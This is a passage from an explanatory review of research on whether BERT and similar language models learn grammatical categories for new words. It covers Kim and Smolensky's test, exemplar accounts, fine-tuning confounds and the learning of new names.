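(The overall figure for verbs and adjectives should be 86.9 if the other two are right, so one of the three is probably a slip.)

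All six results are better than chance, but the three lowest involve adverbs. BERT also needed 51 passes on average, at a very high learning rate, whereas people can often categorize a word after hearing it once. The comparison is a little unfair, because BERT trained on the same single sentence for each word in every pass, so the number of passes partly reflects how far the random vectors had to move.

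### The new vectors as a classifier

Kim and Smolensky point out that their method doesn't require a separate classifier. In effect, though, the two new vectors are one. The test sentences contain neither new word, and the rest of the network is frozen, so the final representation $v$ of each gap is the same as in the original BERT. If we ignore the biases, BERT prefers "blick" to "dax" when

$$(W_{\text{blick}} - W_{\text{dax}})^\top v > 0$$

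This is a hyperplane again. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the noun and verb training sentences, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the final representations of the gaps where the new words belong. If training masks the new words, a step of ordinary gradient descent changes the vector for "blick" by an amount proportional to

$$\big(1 - p(\text{blick} \mid c_1)\big)\,v_1 - p(\text{blick} \mid c_2)\,v_2$$

The vector moves towards the noun gap and away from the verb gap, and the vector for "dax" does the reverse. After training, BERT prefers "blick" roughly when a gap's representation is more like $v_1$ than $v_2$. (This is only approximate, because the optimiser that Kim and Smolensky used rescales each coordinate.)

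The test measures how well a boundary learned from one noun gap and one verb gap works for other gaps. Success is good evidence that masked positions separate by category, since the boundary comes from only two examples, while ordinary probes learn from thousands. But it doesn't show that earlier layers computed the category and used it, because the by-product explanation also predicts success if gaps for the same class have similar final representations.

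A boundary based on two sentences will also reflect their other differences, such as topic. Suppose the horizontal coordinate represents category and the vertical one topic, with the noun gap at (1, 1) and the verb gap at (−1, −1). The side a new gap falls on then depends on the sum of its coordinates, so a noun gap at (1, −2) ends up on the verb side. Kim and Smolensky repeated the experiment with other random seeds and unused tokens, but they used only one pair of training sentences for each pair of categories. The low score for nouns and adverbs could therefore be due to those two sentences.

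A later experiment makes that less likely. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3 8B, a much larger next-word model, on the same sentences. It put the example sentence in the prompt instead of training a vector, and measured which of the two examples made a new sentence more probable. Llama averaged 64% correct. It scored 71% on nouns and verbs but was strongly biased toward verbs, with 99% correct on verb sentences and only 43% on noun sentences.

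Wang and colleagues then gave Llama practice at learning thousands of other words from example sentences. The average rose to 83%, and the score for nouns and adverbs rose from 64% to 81%, so those two training sentences do contain enough information to tell the categories apart. The practice changed only the vectors of two special tokens, one for the new word and one that separates sentences, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its frozen weights.

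### Movement towards known words

Kim and Smolensky warn that passing their test is necessary for abstraction but not sufficient. A model could pass because the new noun resembles a single known noun, so they suggest checking whether a whole region of vectors would work equally well.

Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, tracked the new words' vectors during training. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors moved towards the regions occupied by known words of the right category. This suggests that a new word comes to resemble a group of known words rather than just one. But two dimensions leave out most of the information in the vectors, and the movement alone can't show whether other vectors from the same region would work equally well.

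One would expect this movement from the training step above. During BERT's original training, gaps that hid a noun such as "dog" or "ribbon" pulled that noun's vector towards them. A new word trained on a noun gap gets a similar pull, so its vector should end up near those of other nouns.

Models can also place new words in finer categories. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) taught BERT-base two new nouns, "thax" for a substance that someone sprays or loads and "gorx" for the place where it goes. The 12 training sentences used one verb in one construction, as in "I sprayed the thax onto the door". BERT then chose the right noun 89% of the time across 78 constructions, including "It was the thax that the gorx was sprayed with".

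The vector for "thax" had become more similar to those of mass nouns, and the vector for "gorx" more similar to count nouns' vectors. BERT's predictions for the new words in further sentences also correlated at 0.77 with the original model's predictions for those known nouns. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) similarly found that models could learn a new French noun's gender from a few examples, mostly by updating the noun's vector, and apply it in a different kind of agreement.

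### Abstract category or stored examples

There are two common accounts of how people extend a category to new cases. In one, they have an abstract category, such as "noun", and rules that apply to all its members. In the other, they remember examples (exemplars) and treat a new item like the ones it most resembles. Misra and Kim take the middle position that storing examples can itself produce behaviour that looks like abstraction.

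The two accounts predict the same behaviour for a typical new noun, so a useful test needs cases where their predictions differ. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for such cases in how GPT-J, a next-word model, turns invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". For adjectives in "-able" or "-ish", a rule and a set of remembered examples lead to the same ending. Adjectives in "-ive", such as "pepulative", are more informative because known words of this type can take either ending. The study concludes that GPT-J generalises by analogy with known words.

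The order of learning has turned out to be a poor test. *Humans and transformer LMs* took the early separation of verb classes in GPT-2 as a sign that abstraction drives learning. But Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, got the same order from a learner that only memorises. After $n$ observations of the words that follow a verb, it estimates the probability of word $t$ as

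$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $k$ controls how little each observation changes the estimate. The learner treats each verb separately and has no classes. With 1,000 words and $k = 0.1$, differences between individual verbs appeared first in 98% of runs. With $k = 1$, differences between classes appeared first in 70%.

This is because the original study used different tests to detect the two kinds of difference. The class test requires verbs of different classes to be consistently further apart than verbs of the same class, however small the distances are. The test for individual verbs requires the distances to reach a certain size. A cautious learner keeps all distances small, so it tends to pass the class test first.

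Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the distinction between categories and examples is well defined for networks. "Give" differs from "go" partly in the features it shares with "sell", so learning about "give" already involves learning about its class. This seems true of BERT's word vectors too. Researchers can still test whether a model extends a general pattern to a word that resembles no known word.

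### A verb unlike any other

In English, the object of an active verb usually becomes the subject of the passive. Someone who hears "It blorked that" can therefore form "That was blorked by it" without knowing what "blorked" means. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models this verb in active sentences only, then tested where they put its nouns in passive ones. In one experiment, the verb's subjects were white things and its objects were red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. In another, the subjects were buildings and the objects were vehicles, which fits a few rare uses of verbs such as "house" and "shelter".

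People showed no reliable difference between actives and passives in either experiment, but all the models, including BERT, did worse on passives. A third experiment tested only models, using sentences with people as subjects and drinks as objects, so that "blorked" resembled "drink" or "sip". BERT then did about as well on passives as on actives. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models generalised by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, while people could also use the form alone.

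This test involves more of the network than Kim and Smolensky's, because "blorked" is visible and BERT has to use it to predict other words. The comparison with people is imperfect because Wilson and Frank excluded 38 of their 118 participants, mostly for not learning the training sentences well enough. The result also depends on whether the model connects the active and passive uses of "blorked", and a model could fail to do this even if it treats the word as a verb.

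The models in that study were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) found that recent large models classify invented adjectives and verbs almost perfectly but don't use this knowledge to avoid unconventional combinations. English speakers avoid putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun, as in "the asleep cat", and they extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same type, but even the largest models did not.

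### What fine-tuning can introduce

Training on new words can change the network that the experiment is supposed to test. In an earlier version of the "blorked" experiment, Wilson and colleagues found that BERT couldn't learn the verb's odd preferences if only the verb's vector could change. They therefore let all the weights change, but then the network could treat "blorked" as another "drink" instead of learning those preferences. It could do this by making the subject nouns more like animate beings and the object nouns more like liquids, regardless of what those nouns meant.

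To prevent this, they added a penalty for changing the model's predictions in ordinary text. The penalty reduced the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions to between 0.6 and 1.1, similar to the difference between BERT and DistilBERT. Without it, the divergence was between 5.3 and 14.6 for all models except RoBERTa, which changed far more. With the penalty, BERT placed nouns correctly in 76% of active sentences with the usual word order, but in only 56% of passives with the reverse order. One of the MultiBERTs scored 21% on those passives, well below chance, apparently because it kept the nouns in the order of the training sentences.

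Kim and Smolensky avoided such changes by freezing the rest of the network, but other problems remain. One new word may become more probable than the other in every gap, which could explain why BERT was right in 82% of adverb gaps but only 61% of adjective gaps. Training sentences can also reveal a new word's meaning along with its category, since something that "needs two people" is probably a task or a game. To limit this, Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020) masked the other content words when they taught BERT new verbs in *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*.

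Vectors that need no training avoid most of these problems. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) created 500 invented words by sampling vectors statistically close to those of real words. It then varied each vector only along the direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from other words. This strongly shifted the models' choice between "a" and "an" when they translated a Chinese sentence containing an invented word. Repeating the experiment with a direction that separates nouns from verbs would show whether BERT uses that distinction to predict neighbouring words.

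### New names

No one seems to have run Kim and Smolensky's test on named-entity types. The closest evidence comes from models trained to label names or perform other tasks. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal et al., 2020) compared full systems with versions that received only a name's context. Context had some influence, but high accuracy came mainly from learning the names themselves. When the context-only system was wrong, people also mostly failed to infer the type from context, so many sentences may not contain enough clues.

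*What's in a Name?* (2020) replaced names with others of the same type and found that models based on BERT were surprisingly sensitive to the change. This suggests that the models rely on information about particular names as well as their types. A direct test would be to train BERT on one new name in "[MASK] was born in May" and another in "the mayor of [MASK]", then compare the probabilities it assigns to each name in other gaps for people and places.
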